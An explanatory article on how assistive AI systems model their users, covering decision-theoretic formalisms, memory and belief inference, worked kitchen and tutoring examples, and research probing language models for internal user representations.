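# What an assistive AI system should model about its user: internal state, observations, policy and rewards

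## Assistance as a problem shared by a user and an assistant

An assistive AI system works alongside a person and takes actions meant to help with their task. Examples include an email client that drafts replies, a menu that reorders its items, a tutor that picks the next foreign word to practise and a robot arm that helps someone grasp a cup. Each relies on assumptions about its user. A user model is any representation of the user that contains such assumptions, from a single error rate to a full simulation of a person.

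The term "user model" predates current systems by decades. *The Role of User Models in Cooperative Interactive Systems* (Kass and Finin, 1989) uses it broadly enough to include a station attendant's assumptions about a traveller. When a traveller asks whether the attendant can say when the next airport train leaves, the attendant assumes that the traveller wants to hear the time and probably wants to board. The paper sorts the contents of user models into goals, plans, preferences, and knowledge and beliefs. Much of the later work draws instead on decision theory, the mathematics of choosing actions under uncertainty, which leads to a somewhat different division: the user's internal state, what the user perceives, how the user chooses actions, and what the user wants.

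A kitchen with two cupboards shows the difference. The tea used to be in the left cupboard with the coffee. Yesterday someone moved the tea to the right cupboard and put a new label on its door. This morning the user opens the left cupboard while a household assistant that can speak and fetch things watches. What should the assistant do?

### States, actions, policies and rewards

A state describes everything that affects what happens next. In the kitchen it includes where the tea is, which doors are open and what the labels read. An action is something an agent can do in that state, such as opening a door or saying a sentence. The transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that state $s$ turns into state $s'$ after action $a$, and the reward function $R(s, a, s')$ gives a number for how good or bad that step was. These four components make up a Markov decision process, or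 MDP. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. If earlier events also matter, modellers include them in the state, which makes the problem larger.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the agent's rule for acting: the probability that it picks action $a$ in state $s$. Solving an MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward over the $K$ steps of the interaction,

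$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(s_k, a_k, s_{k+1})\right].$$

An assistant rarely sees the whole state. It can see that the left door is open but not whether the user wants tea. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) handles this by adding a set of possible observations and a function $O(o \mid s', a)$, the probability of observing $o$ after action $a$ leads to state $s'$. The agent must then act on what it has observed so far, usually by keeping a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state.

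With two or more agents, each with its own observations and rewards, a POMDP becomes a partially observable stochastic game. If all the agents receive the same reward, it is usually called a decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP.

### A round of interaction

Gori, Nioche and colleagues describe assistance as such a two-player game in *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces*, a 2026 paper for the human-computer interaction conference CHI. The task, the user and the assistant each have a state, written $s_T$, $s_U$ and $s_A$, and these together form the joint state $S$. Each round has four steps.

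1. The user perceives some part of the joint state. The observation function $P_U(o_U \mid S)$ gives the probability of each observation $o_U$. The user's internal state then changes from $s_U$ to $s'_U$ with probability $P_U(s'_U \mid o_U, s_U)$, the internal transition function.
2. The user picks an action from the policy $\pi_U(a_U \mid s'_U, o_U)$, and the task changes according to an external transition function, $P(s'_T \mid s_T, a_U)$.
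3. The assistant observes, and updates its own internal state, through functions of the same form.
4. The assistant acts, and the task changes again.

In the kitchen, the user glances at the doors, forms or keeps a belief about where the tea is, and reaches for a handle. The assistant sees the hand on the left door, revises its estimate of the situation, and speaks or stays silent.

Any of these functions can also return a reward. CoopIHC's *The Interaction Model*, a documentation page for the software library that goes with the paper, explains that looking takes time or satisfies curiosity, and that drawing a conclusion takes mental effort. Squinting at a small label, for example, can bring a negative reward even when the user manages to read it. Turn-taking doesn't make the model less general, because Gori and colleagues can turn it into an ordinary stochastic game by giving whichever agent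 is waiting a move that does nothing. Known results about such games therefore apply to the model.

The paper's definition of assistance follows from this set-up. Let $r_{U,k}$ be the reward the user receives at step $k$. The expected total for a given pair of policies is

$$J_U(\pi_U, \pi_A) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k r_{U,k}\right],$$

and the best assistance is the assistant policy that makes this total as large as possible:

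$$\pi_A^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi_A} J_U(\pi_U, \pi_A).$$

The sum in the definition runs over the whole interaction, so an action that is slightly worse for the user now but benefits them later, such as asking a question, can count as good help. Because the score is the user's, a recommender that maximises clicks assists, in this sense, only to the extent that clicks track what the user gets out of the recommendations.

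The assistant usually has no access to $r_{U,k}$. It may also have reason to optimise something slightly different, for instance the long-run interest of a user who favours short-term gains. Gori and colleagues therefore give the two agents separate reward functions instead of using the simpler Dec-POMDP, in which both share one. Their definition uses the user's real rewards, but any working system has to use a designer's guess at them.

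### Four things to model

Gori and colleagues' model has four components: observation functions, internal transition functions, policies and external transition functions. The external transition function describes the task, such as what happens to a cupboard door when someone pulls it, so a description of the user can leave it out. The other three describe the user directly. The internal state belongs with the internal transition function that changes it, and the rewards, which the paper spreads across all the components, form a natural group. A description of the user therefore has four parts: the internal state with its transitions, the observation function, the policy and the rewards.

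The paper has no four-way list of user models, so the regrouping goes a step beyond it. The closest equivalent is in CoopIHC's *Quick Start*, where an agent, human or artificial, consists of an internal state, an observation engine, an inference engine and a policy. That list leaves out rewards. In Kass and Finin's 1989 list, goals and preferences correspond to rewards, knowledge and beliefs to internal state, and plans roughly to policy, but there is no heading for perception.

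Each of the four objects supplies its own explanation of the open left cupboard.

The user may want coffee, which is a fact about rewards, and the assistant should then leave the user alone or hand over the coffee. Or the user may want tea and believe that it is still on the left. That belief is part of the internal state, and the assistant should say that the tea has moved. If the user looked at the new label but could not read it, the problem is in the observation function, and the assistant should read the label aloud and print a larger one for tomorrow. Or the user may know where the tea is and have read the label, but reached for the old door out of habit. That slip belongs to the policy, and the best response is to wait a second for the user to notice.

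Choosing the wrong one of these is a nuisance at best. A user who prefers coffee does not want to be lectured about tea, and telling a user who struggles to read small print where the tea is will not help them read the next label.

The boundaries between internal state, observations, policy and rewards are partly a matter of convention. Gori and colleagues point out that imperfect memory can be modeled as an internal state that decays or as a faulty observation of something the user once knew. Goals can also be classified in more than one way. In the paper's example of a person steering a cursor, the target is part of the user's internal state. Counting it under rewards instead separates what the person wants from what the person believes, and the assistant in the kitchen example needs that distinction to decide whether to speak.

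### The user as environment or as agent

A designer could instead treat the user as part of the environment. From the assistant's side, each round then consists of a state, the assistant's action, and a new state, and whatever the user does in between is part of how the environment changes. The problem becomes an ordinary MDP or POMDP with one agent, which many off-the-shelf methods can solve, at least approximately.

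Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) take this approach in *AvE*. Their assistant does not know the human's policy, so they include the effects of the human's actions in the environment's transition function. They reward the assistant for raising an estimate of the human's empowerment (roughly, how much the human's actions influence what happens next) rather than for pursuing a guess at the human's goal.

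The approach assumes that the user's behaviour does not change. Suppose the assistant has learned that when it stays quiet in the morning, the user opens the left-hand cupboard. Within a week the user has learned that the tea is now in the right-hand cupboard, and opens that one instead when the assistant stays quiet. The transition function has changed, although the cupboards have not. Learning algorithms for MDPs are guaranteed to reach the best policy only if transitions are stationary, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same probability of leading to each outcome. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) likewise says that treating other agents as part of the environment is exact while their behaviour is fixed and fails while they are learning.

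Gori and colleagues add a second problem, credit assignment. A user may learn to work around a poor assistant, for example by checking both cupboards every time. The user still makes the tea, so the assistant's useless actions get a good score.

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) used simulations to test how an assistant's model of the user affects its help. A multi-armed bandit is a repeated choice among options whose payoffs the chooser has to discover by trying them. The experiment measured regret, the reward lost compared with always taking the best option, over 100,000 runs with various simulated humans. An assistant with the correct model of how the human learns lowered regret for most of them. An assistant that assumed the human already knew the payoffs, and chose well apart from random errors, could do worse than no assistant. This second assistant also treated the user as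 an agent, but that is not enough if the model leaves out how the user's knowledge changes.

The two-agent view makes new kinds of help possible when the assistant's model of the user is right. An assistant that represents what the user has and has not seen can predict that the user will reach for the left door. It can also hold separate policies for different types of user, such as experts and novices, and work out which type it is helping. Finally, it can infer the intention behind a user's action.

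The contrast is less sharp than the two labels suggest, though. A user who learns by a fixed rule can count as part of a stationary environment if the state includes what the user has learned so far. Gori and colleagues expect a deployed assistant to run on a single-agent model, and they argue for two agents mostly as a way to design one. Designers who think of the user as an agent have to write down the user's beliefs, perception and goals as hidden variables, which makes it possible to predict some behavior that would otherwise look like noise.

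### Fixing the user's policy

The step from two agents to one is a piece of bookkeeping. Assume that the designers know the user's observation function, internal transition function and policy, and leave aside, for simplicity, anything the user can see of the assistant's internal state. The assistant acts, the task changes, and then the user observes, updates and acts. Multiplying the probabilities along this chain, and summing over the intermediate events, gives one transition function for the task and the user together:

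$$T(s''_T, s'_U \mid s_T, s_U, a_A) = \sum_{s'_T,\, o_U,\, a_U} P(s'_T \mid s_T, a_A)\, P_U(o_U \mid s'_T, s_U)\, P_U(s'_U \mid o_U, s_U)\, \pi_U(a_U \mid s'_U, o_U)\, P(s''_T \mid s'_T, a_U).$$

Only the assistant's action is left to choose, so this is a single-agent problem. It is a POMDP because the assistant cannot see $s_U$. The user's internal state, observations and policy are part of the transition function, and the user's rewards determine the assistant's score. The user's behaviour can change even though the policy is fixed. For example, the user can still learn where the tea is, because the learning happens in $s_U$.

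*AssistanceZero* (2025) relies on the same equivalence in assistance games, where the assistant does not know the reward function that scores it. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026) covers a middle case in which the designers know the form of the user's behaviour but not its parameters. The assistant proposes changes to a design, and the user accepts or rejects them. If the parameters were known, the user model would be the transition function of an MDP. Since they are not, the assistant keeps a probability distribution over them, updates it after every user response, and plans with that distribution as part of the state. This makes the problem a Bayes-adaptive MDP.

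Gori and colleagues explain that the model's use also depends on which policies are known. If both are known, there is nothing to solve, and the model can be used to simulate and evaluate an interface. If only the assistant's policy is known, solving the problem predicts how people will behave, for instance how they type when autocorrect is on. If only the user's policy is known, the solution is a design for an assistant. The problem is a full game only when both policies have to be learned at once, as with an interface that adapts to users who are adapting to it.

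### Why the full game is out of reach

Earlier work had shown that an MDP with a limited number of steps can be solved in polynomial time, meaning time that grows as a fixed power of the problem's size. The corresponding POMDP is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with polynomial memory, and it probably has no polynomial-time algorithm. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) proves that the Dec-POMDP with a limited number of steps is complete for NEXP (nondeterministic exponential time), even with only two agents, so no polynomial-time algorithm for it exists. The worst case most likely takes doubly exponential time, an exponential of an exponential. A stochastic game with separate rewards is at least as hard, because it includes the Dec-POMDP as a special case.

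Planning is harder for two agents than for one because neither knows everything the other has seen or will do. An agent's full plan names an action for every history of observations it might have had. With two possible observations at each of ten steps, there are 2,046 such histories, and with two possible actions, there are $2^{2046}$ plans for each agent. A lone agent can avoid most of this complexity by condensing any history into a belief about the state and acting on that belief. Two agents with separate observations cannot do the same, because the value of each one's action depends on what the other has seen and will do in response.

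The proof shows the same thing with a puzzle about covering a huge grid with tiles so that neighbours match. Each agent sees one position on the grid, but not its partner's, and names a tile for it. The pair loses a point for a mismatch. They can be sure of a perfect score only if both follow the same flawless plan for the entire grid, which is hard to find.

These are worst-case results, and many real tasks have structure that makes them easier. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, identified restricted classes whose difficulty ranges from NEXP down to P, for example when the agents' actions affect separate parts of the world and the task has a clear goal. Letting the agents communicate can improve their performance, but it did not lower the worst-case complexity of any class they considered.

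Fixing the user's policy therefore simplifies the problem considerably, but does not make it easy. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) studied a case in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* where the assistant has a model of the user's policy and only the goal is hidden. Finding the best help is still PSPACE-complete, even if every action is deterministic. In practice designers use approximations, which can also fail. On the building task in *AssistanceZero*, PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, did not find a good assistant even with the human policy held fixed.

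### How active the user is

The four objects are one way to sort user models. *Interactive AI with a Theory of Mind* (Çelikok, Peltola and colleagues, 2019) instead sorts them by how active they assume the user to be. At level 1, the designers prescribe the user's behaviour and the system learns nothing about the individual, however sophisticated the simulation. At level 2, the system learns a profile, such as the user's tastes, but treats the user's responses as mere reactions. Most recommender systems work this way. At level 3, the modelled user plans, but assumes that the system stays the same. At level 4, the modelled user plans knowing that the system adapts, so the system's model of the user has to include the user's model of the system.

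The levels in this ordering do not correspond one to one with the four objects. For example, a model of what the user wants can be a list of tastes at level 2 or the aim behind a plan at level 3. In the terms of Gori and colleagues, level 4 adds a belief about the assistant to the user's internal state, and a policy that uses this belief.

Çelikok and colleagues tested whether the extra modelling helps in a version of Twenty Questions. Ten participants each chose target words, 20 in total, and answered yes or no when the AI asked whether other words were relevant to the target. One version of the AI assumed that the answers came from a fixed profile of relevance. The other assumed that people consider what the AI will ask next when they choose their answers. Participants did better with the second version, and the difference was statistically significant after 12 questions. The study is small,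 and its instructions favoured this result because they told participants to help the AI find the word as fast as possible, which encouraged strategic answers.

Nobody gives such instructions to a person making tea. But after a month with the assistant, a user may have noticed that it fetches the tea whenever the left door opens, and may now open that door to get the assistant to fetch it.

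## The user's internal state: beliefs, memory, skill and fatigue

A model of the user's internal state includes an estimate of the current state, such as what the user believes, remembers or can do, and a rule for how that state changes, called the internal transition function. In the kitchen example, the estimate might be that the user believes the tea is in the left cupboard. The rule might be that reading the new label corrects this belief, and that the correction fades if the user makes no tea for a month.

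An assistant that knows only the current state can tell the user where the tea is today. But to decide whether to tell them again next week, the assistant has to predict whether they will still remember where it is.

Gori and colleagues count abilities as part of the user's internal state and assume that designers can express each one as a value, such as a number from one to ten for expertise. The assistant usually cannot observe these values, and sometimes the user can't either. The internal state also keeps the Markov assumption workable, because a single value, such as the strength of a memory, can represent everything the user saw earlier.

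### Traits and passing states

A user's frustration with a text editor can rise and fall within a minute, while their tendency to get frustrated may stay the same for years. *Who's Asking For Help?* (Hui and Boutilier, 2006) describes a help system that infers both. The system, designed with mildly impaired users in mind, suggests completions for half-typed words, and the hard part was deciding when to interrupt the user with a suggestion.

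The model has two temporary states, frustration and need for help, and four fixed traits: the tendencies to become frustrated, to need help, to get distracted and to work independently. The possible levels of these traits combine into 36 user types. The tendency to become frustrated acts through the transition function, making frustration more likely at the next moment, while independence directly affects whether someone accepts a suggestion.

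A dynamic Bayesian network links each variable probabilistically to the others and to its own value one step earlier. A trait is a variable that stays the same from step to step. When the user erases many characters, hammers a key or pauses, the system updates its probabilities for both traits and temporary states. It then shows a suggestion if the expected benefit, given the chance that the user accepts it, outweighs the expected harm of an unwanted interruption.

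In simulations, the system's beliefs converged on the correct type in all 36 cases, after 20 to 150 words of typing. However, the simulated users came from the same model the system used to interpret them, so this result mostly confirms that the calculation works.

Real people gave the system less evidence to work with. Hui and Boutilier recorded 45 people typing on a Dvorak keyboard, an unfamiliar layout that slowed them down. Frustration rarely led to physical actions such as jamming the keys. Instead, people sighed, paused or showed no reaction.

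In a pilot study with four more users, nobody ranked the adaptive help first. Three preferred constant suggestions. The fourth liked constant suggestions and no suggestions equally, and ranked both above adaptive help because he could not predict when the adaptive system would make a suggestion. Software delays accounted for part of the result. Another cause was that the system held back suggestions even though it had inferred that all four users were needy and dependent, which was plausible for beginners. It did so because Hui and Boutilier had fixed the rewards and penalties in advance. Even with an accurate estimate of the users' state, the system could give the wrong help if the assumed rewards were wrong.

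### Memory

A language tutor has an advantage over most assistants because it can test the user's internal state by asking a question. *Improving Artificial Teachers by Considering How People Learn and Forget* (Nioche, Murena et al., 2021) describes a vocabulary teacher with two modules. The "psychologist" estimates the learner's chance of recalling each word, and the "planner" uses these estimates to choose the next word.

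The psychologist assumes that memory decays exponentially. The chance of recalling a word is

$$p = e^{-\alpha (1-\beta)^{n-1} \Delta t},$$

where $n$ is the number of times the learner has seen the word and $\Delta t$ is the time since the last presentation. The initial forgetting rate is $\alpha$, and $\beta$, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much each further presentation slows forgetting.

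If $\alpha = 0.5$ per day and $\beta = 0.5$, the chance of recall one day after the first presentation is $e^{-0.5}$, or 61%. Each later presentation halves the forgetting rate, so the chance after one day rises to 78% for the second presentation, 88% for the third and 94% for the fourth. The teacher counts a word as known while the chance of recall is at least 90%. By that standard, the learner knows this word for about five hours after the first presentation and about 40 hours after the fourth.

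The teacher has a record of when it showed each word, so only $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are unknown. Once it has estimated them, the formula gives the current chance of recall and how that chance will change. The teacher starts with a grid of 10,000 combinations of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, all equally likely, and updates their probabilities with Bayes' rule after every answer.

Suppose, for example, that a learner's forgetting rate for a word is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1 per day, and the learner misses the word a day after first seeing it. A slow forgetter would miss it about 10% of the time and a fast forgetter 63% of the time, so the probability of fast forgetting rises from 50% to 87%. The teacher keeps a separate estimate for each combination of learner and word, which allows for words that only some people find hard.

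Nioche and colleagues tested two planners, both meant to maximise the number of words known on the day of a final test. The greedy planner ignores the test date. It reviews a word if the probability of recalling any word has dropped below 90%, and otherwise introduces a new one. The conservative planner first simulates the remaining sessions, and introduces a new word only if the learner could know it and all the earlier words by the end.

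Fifty-three people then studied Japanese characters for six days and took a test on the seventh. Each had one session a day with a model-based teacher and another with the Leitner system, a common flashcard rule that shows a card less often after a correct answer and more often after a wrong one. The conservative planner did no better than Leitner, although it had done best in earlier simulations where the learners forgot exactly as the formula predicts. People learned more characters with the greedy planner than with Leitner, but retained a smaller share of the characters they had seen.

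Nioche and colleagues suspect that the memory model is at fault. A greedy planner needs only a roughly correct estimate of what the learner knows now, whereas a planner that simulates a whole week feeds each prediction into the next, so errors in the transition function add up. The formula doesn't account for guessing. Participants chose from six possible answers, so a pure guess was right one time in six, but the psychologist treats every correct answer as remembered. The formula also doesn't account for confusion between similar characters, such as those for "eight" and "people".

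### Inferring beliefs from actions

Most assistants cannot quiz their users and have to work backwards from what they do. Bayesian theory of mind is a formal account of how an observer can do this. The observer assumes that people plan sensibly given what they believe and want, and looks for the beliefs and desires that would best explain the behaviour:

$$P(b, r \mid a) \propto P(a \mid b, r)\, P(b, r).$$

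Here $b$ is a belief, $r$ a desire and $a$ the observed action. The term $P(a \mid b, r)$ comes from a planning model that predicts what someone with that belief and desire would do. Bayes' rule then inverts the model to infer the belief and desire from the action.

In the kitchen, suppose the assistant is initially 70% sure that the user wants tea rather than coffee. It also gives a 50% chance that the user still thinks the tea is on the left, where the coffee is. Suppose also that, 95% of the time, people open the cupboard they believe holds what they want. After the user opens the left cupboard, the probability that they want tea and have an outdated belief about where it is becomes 52%, and the probability that they want coffee becomes 45%. The remaining 3% is the probability that they want tea, know where it is, and opened the wrong cupboard.

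Next, the user looks past the coffee and keeps searching. If someone who wanted tea would do this 90% of the time and someone who wanted coffee only 5% of the time, the probability that the user holds the outdated belief rises to 91%. The assistant can now speak up with some confidence. It had to work out what the user believed and wanted together, because the first action fitted two pairs of belief and desire almost equally well.

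Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum set out the approach for inferring goals in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009) and for inferring beliefs and desires together in *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2011). In the 2011 paper, a hungry student passes one food truck, walks on to see which truck is parked behind a building, and then turns back to the first. People who watch this tend to conclude that the student was hoping for a third truck, which wasn't there. Inverse planning gives the same answer, since the detour makes sense only if the student wanted the third truck and did not know whether it had come.

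The method can also track beliefs as they change. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) does so for a simulated forager with two boxes that may hold a reward. The method used 5,000 time points of observations and actions to estimate the forager's internal model and reconstruct its changing beliefs about the boxes. The reconstructed beliefs correlated strongly with the true ones, but this comparison isn't possible for a person, whose true beliefs are not recorded.

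### Mistaken beliefs about how things work

People can be wrong about what their actions do, as well as about where the tea is. A beginner steering a robot arm may underestimate how far it drifts after they release the joystick. The steering looks clumsy, but it would be nearly right if the arm behaved as the beginner expects. Such mistaken expectations account for at least part of what people call a lack of skill.

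Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, estimate this kind of mistaken belief. They distinguish the real transition function $T$ from the user's internal dynamics model $\hat T$, the transition function that the user believes in. The user picks actions according to

$$\pi_U(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}}, \qquad Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \hat T}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\right],$$

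where $V(s) = \log \sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)}$. $Q(s,a)$ measures how good an action looks to the user once they count its later effects, and $\gamma$ sets how much the future matters. This is a noisily rational user, who picks better actions more often but not always, with "better" judged by the user's own understanding of the controls.

Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the user's understanding is correct and solves for the rewards. Reddy and colleagues start with tasks whose rewards they know and solve for $\hat T$ instead:

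1. The user performs several tasks with known goals, while the system records each state and action.
2. The system searches for the $\hat T$ that makes the recorded actions most probable.
3. In a new task with an unknown goal, the system uses $\hat T$ to work out where the user expects an action $a_U$ to lead. It then carries out whichever action really leads there, or comes closest:

$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{a} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\hat T(\cdot \mid s, a_U)\,\|\,T(\cdot \mid s, a)\right).$$

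The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the real distribution of outcomes is from the expected one.

Suppose the robot arm faces the user, so pushing the stick left moves its hand to the user's right, and the user keeps forgetting this. On the known tasks, the user pushes right whenever the cup is on the right. The system learns that this user expects the hand to move in the same direction as the stick. Later, the user pushes left without stating a goal, and the system moves the hand to the user's left.

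The recordings have to cover more than one task. If the user only reaches for a red cup, their actions also fit a belief that every push of the stick leads to the red cup. Recording them reaching for a blue cup too rules this out. Reddy and colleagues can also restrict the believed outcomes to ones that some action could produce. Both measures made the estimates more accurate in simulation.

They also tested the method on 12 people who played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft gently between two flags. The estimated dynamics explained the players' actions better than the game's real dynamics did, and the system used the estimate to help the players land. In a separate simulation, inverse reinforcement learning recovered a misguided user's rewards correctly when it used the estimated $\hat T$, but not when it assumed that the user understood the world correctly.

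This approach assumes that $\hat T$ stays fixed. That assumption suits someone who has practised with a robot arm and still finds it unintuitive, but not a beginner who is improving quickly. The help also works around the user's mistaken belief without correcting it. An assistant could instead try to correct the belief by changing what the user sees.

### Beliefs distorted by forgetting

People who understand their surroundings still act on false beliefs if they forget what they saw. Someone who has mislaid a phone may look in places that make no sense to an onlooker who watched them put it down. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models a user who reasons correctly from a faulty memory.

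At each step, the user stores a new observation, and any stored observation may then become corrupted. The user forms a belief from whatever remains:

$$m_t \sim P_\theta(\,\cdot \mid m_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad b_t = P(s_t \mid m_t).$$

Here $m_t$ is the user's corrupted memory, $b_t$ is the resulting belief, and $\theta$ is the user's forgetting rate, a fixed trait. Forgetting one old observation can change the user's view of everything that followed, so the model has to recompute the belief from the whole remembered history each time.

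The task is a T-maze, a classic test of working memory. A simulated user looks at an object in a room at the bottom of the T, then walks to the top and turns towards the matching object. Turning the correct way earns a reward, which shrinks with every step. Here $\theta$ is the chance, at each step, that any one stored sighting of the object disappears.

Zhu and colleagues trained a policy for each of 11 forgetting rates, $\theta$. With perfect memory, the user glances at the object and goes straight to the right arm. At $\theta = 0.4$, the user lingers to collect extra sightings, which looks like indecision but improves the chance of remembering. The user still remembers a single sighting after three steps with probability $0.6^3$, about 22%, but remembers at least one of three equally old sightings with probability 52%. At $\theta = 0.7$, the user sometimes sets off, forgets and goes back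 to check. At $\theta = 1$, looking is useless, so the user guesses without looking.

An assistant that watches this user has to infer the forgetting rate and the current contents of memory together. The number of possible corrupted histories explodes with time, so Zhu and colleagues use a nested particle filter. A particle is a single concrete guess, with a weight that reflects how well it has explained the user's behaviour so far. Each outer particle is a guess at $\theta$, and it carries a set of inner particles, which are guesses at what a user with that $\theta$ now remembers. At every step the filter:

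1. applies the forgetting process to each guessed memory;
2. works out the belief that would follow from it;
3. calculates how likely a user with that belief would be to take the action just observed;
4. raises or lowers the weights accordingly.

After 100 steps, the average error in $\theta$ was below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 90% of the initial error was gone by step 45. In one run with a true rate of 0.4, the filter's estimate wavered between 0.4 and 0.6 for a while because both rates lead to similar behaviour.

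The assistant could stay silent, remind the user of an earlier sighting for a small penalty, or suggest a move for a larger one. It learned to mostly leave users with good memories alone. It gave moderately forgetful users reminders, often just before the turn, and some suggested moves. When $\theta$ was 0.9 or higher, it relied more on suggested moves, since these users would probably forget a reminder before they could use it. The assistant uses its estimate of what the user remembers to decide when to help, and its estimate of $\theta$ to choose a kind of help that will last.

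The users were all simulated. They forgot exactly as the assistant assumed, and the true value of $\theta$ was always among the values it considered. Nioche and colleagues' conservative planner also did well under such conditions, before it was tested on human learners. Zhu and colleagues expect their memory model to be too simple for realistic users.

### When fatigue looks like low motivation

Fatigue and low motivation can produce almost the same behaviour. A learner who slows down and starts to skip questions after half an hour with a vocabulary tutor may be tired, or may have stopped caring about the words. Fatigue is part of the internal state, while low motivation concerns rewards, because the learner values the result less.

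A small model shows the problem. Let $v$ be the value the learner places on answering the next question and $c$ the effort it takes, and let the chance of answering be

$$P(\text{answer}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v - c)}}.$$

With $v = 3$ and $c = 1$, the learner answers 88% of the time. This drops to 50% if fatigue raises the effort $c$ to 3, or if boredom lowers the value $v$ to 1. Only the difference between $v$ and $c$ affects the behaviour, so the tutor cannot tell which one changed by counting skipped questions, however long it counts.

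A tired learner needs to stop, while a bored one may need different material. A tutor that mistakes fatigue for boredom and introduces new words makes things worse.

Fatigue and lack of interest have different transition functions. Fatigue builds up with work and falls with rest, whereas a ten-minute break does little for a learner who finds the words pointless. The tutor can therefore suggest a short break and see whether the learner's answers recover. If they don't, it can try a new topic of similar difficulty. Neither test is conclusive, since tired people often lose interest and dull work is tiring, but each makes one explanation more likely.

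Hui and Boutilier faced a similar problem. In their model, pausing and browsing through menus can mean either that users need help or that they are distracted. The system considers both explanations until other behaviour favours one. Erasing many characters, for example, suggests that users need help but not that they are distracted. This only works if users show such distinguishing behaviour, and the people in Hui and Boutilier's recordings often showed none.

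### Whether hidden states are more than labels

A forgetting rate can't be observed directly, and a sceptic might say that such terms only redescribe the behaviour they are meant to explain. For example, a poor memory is supposed to explain why a learner gets words wrong, but the wrong answers are the evidence for the poor memory. On this view, hidden states are just convenient labels, and an assistant could do without them by recording what the user does.

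An estimate of the user's hidden state can predict behaviour in situations that the record doesn't cover. A table of how often the robot arm's user pushes the stick left when reaching for the red cup is no use once the cup moves. An estimate of how the user thinks the arm responds still applies, because it doesn't depend on a particular goal. Reddy and colleagues rely on this when they fit that estimate, $\hat T$, on known tasks and then use it where they don't know what the user wants.

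A forgetting rate can also be used to predict what the learner will remember after breaks they have never taken, so unlike a mere label, it can be wrong about them. The conservative planner performed poorly with human learners, which is some evidence that the exponential formula predicts less well over a week than over the next few minutes.

The reply does not show that the user's brain contains anything like $\alpha$ or $\hat T$. Two different accounts of the same person may predict their behavior equally well, and a designer then has little reason to choose between them unless they would lead the system to help differently.

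### Representations of the user inside language models

So far, designers have chosen the hidden variables. A chatbot built on a large language model has no variable labelled "expertise" or "age", yet its answers may depend on estimates of them. Researchers look for these estimates in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a conversation. The estimates are separate from any written notes a product stores about its users.

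In 2024 Chen and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict four attributes of a user from the activations of Llama-2-Chat. Their paper, *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, proposed letting users see and change such inferences. The "reading" probes used activations after a prompt that asked the model about the user, while the "control" probes, which served to steer the model, used activations at the end of the user's own message.

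The accuracies were high, but Garg (2026, *How High Is 0.6?*) checked how much of this the text alone could explain. Garg trained a classifier on counts of short word and letter sequences from the same conversations, without a language model.

| Attribute | Wording alone | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
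| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The wording was about as informative as the activations. Two language models had written the conversations, playing users with a given age or income, so the text contained clues to these attributes by design. This left the probes little to add. For gender, they scored 0.02 higher than the wording alone, out of a possible gain of 0.08. Garg concludes that these scores neither establish nor rule out a user model inside Llama-2-Chat. Settling the question would require conversations whose wording does not reveal the attribute.

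Later work has moved towards less obvious clues. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) examines how stereotypes shape what models infer from hints such as a taste for beer or for trips to the mall. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) tests inference from conversation histories alone. When asked to guess users' demographics, the model Kimi beat the strategy of always naming the most common group only for gender and English proficiency. Linear probes on Gemma and Llama generally beat that strategy in some of the later layers. Because the models differ, these results don't show that a single model encodes more than its answers show.

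Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, looked for a language model's view of its user, accurate or not. After a conversation, they asked the model multiple-choice questions about the user and treated its answer probabilities as its "beliefs". They then ran two frozen copies of the model, one on the conversation and the other on the question alone. A small trainable link compressed the first copy's activations into 128 numbers and added them to the second copy's activations. They trained the link until the second copy gave the same answers as a model that had the full conversation, so the 128 numbers had to contain whatever information from the conversation the answers depended on.

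Probes trained on explicit cues appear to learn to spot the cues. They scored 0.98 or 0.99 on text with cues, measured by F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1. On natural conversations, they dropped to around 0.4, while probes on the 128 numbers scored 0.66 to 0.68.

Holmov and colleagues also changed the numbers to see whether the answers would change. In Llama-3.1-8B, pushing them towards a different attribute value flipped 78% of the answers about that attribute, compared with 21% for the same kind of push on the raw activations and 13% for a random push. The edits also flipped 37% of the answers about other attributes, so they were far from specific to the target attribute. Edits could also change a film recommendation, and changing the user's inferred intent affected whether the model refused a request. Wording alone cannot explain these effects because the text stayed the same,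 so they are the better evidence that something inside the model works as a user model.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traces how a model infers gender from remarks about lifting weights at the gym and identifies individual neurons that respond to gender-related text.

Most of the user attributes examined in probing studies are lasting, such as age, gender and education. Education is at best a rough proxy for what a reader knows about a given topic. It would be more useful for a model explaining a proof to track which step the reader has just misunderstood, but these studies provide much less evidence about such temporary states.

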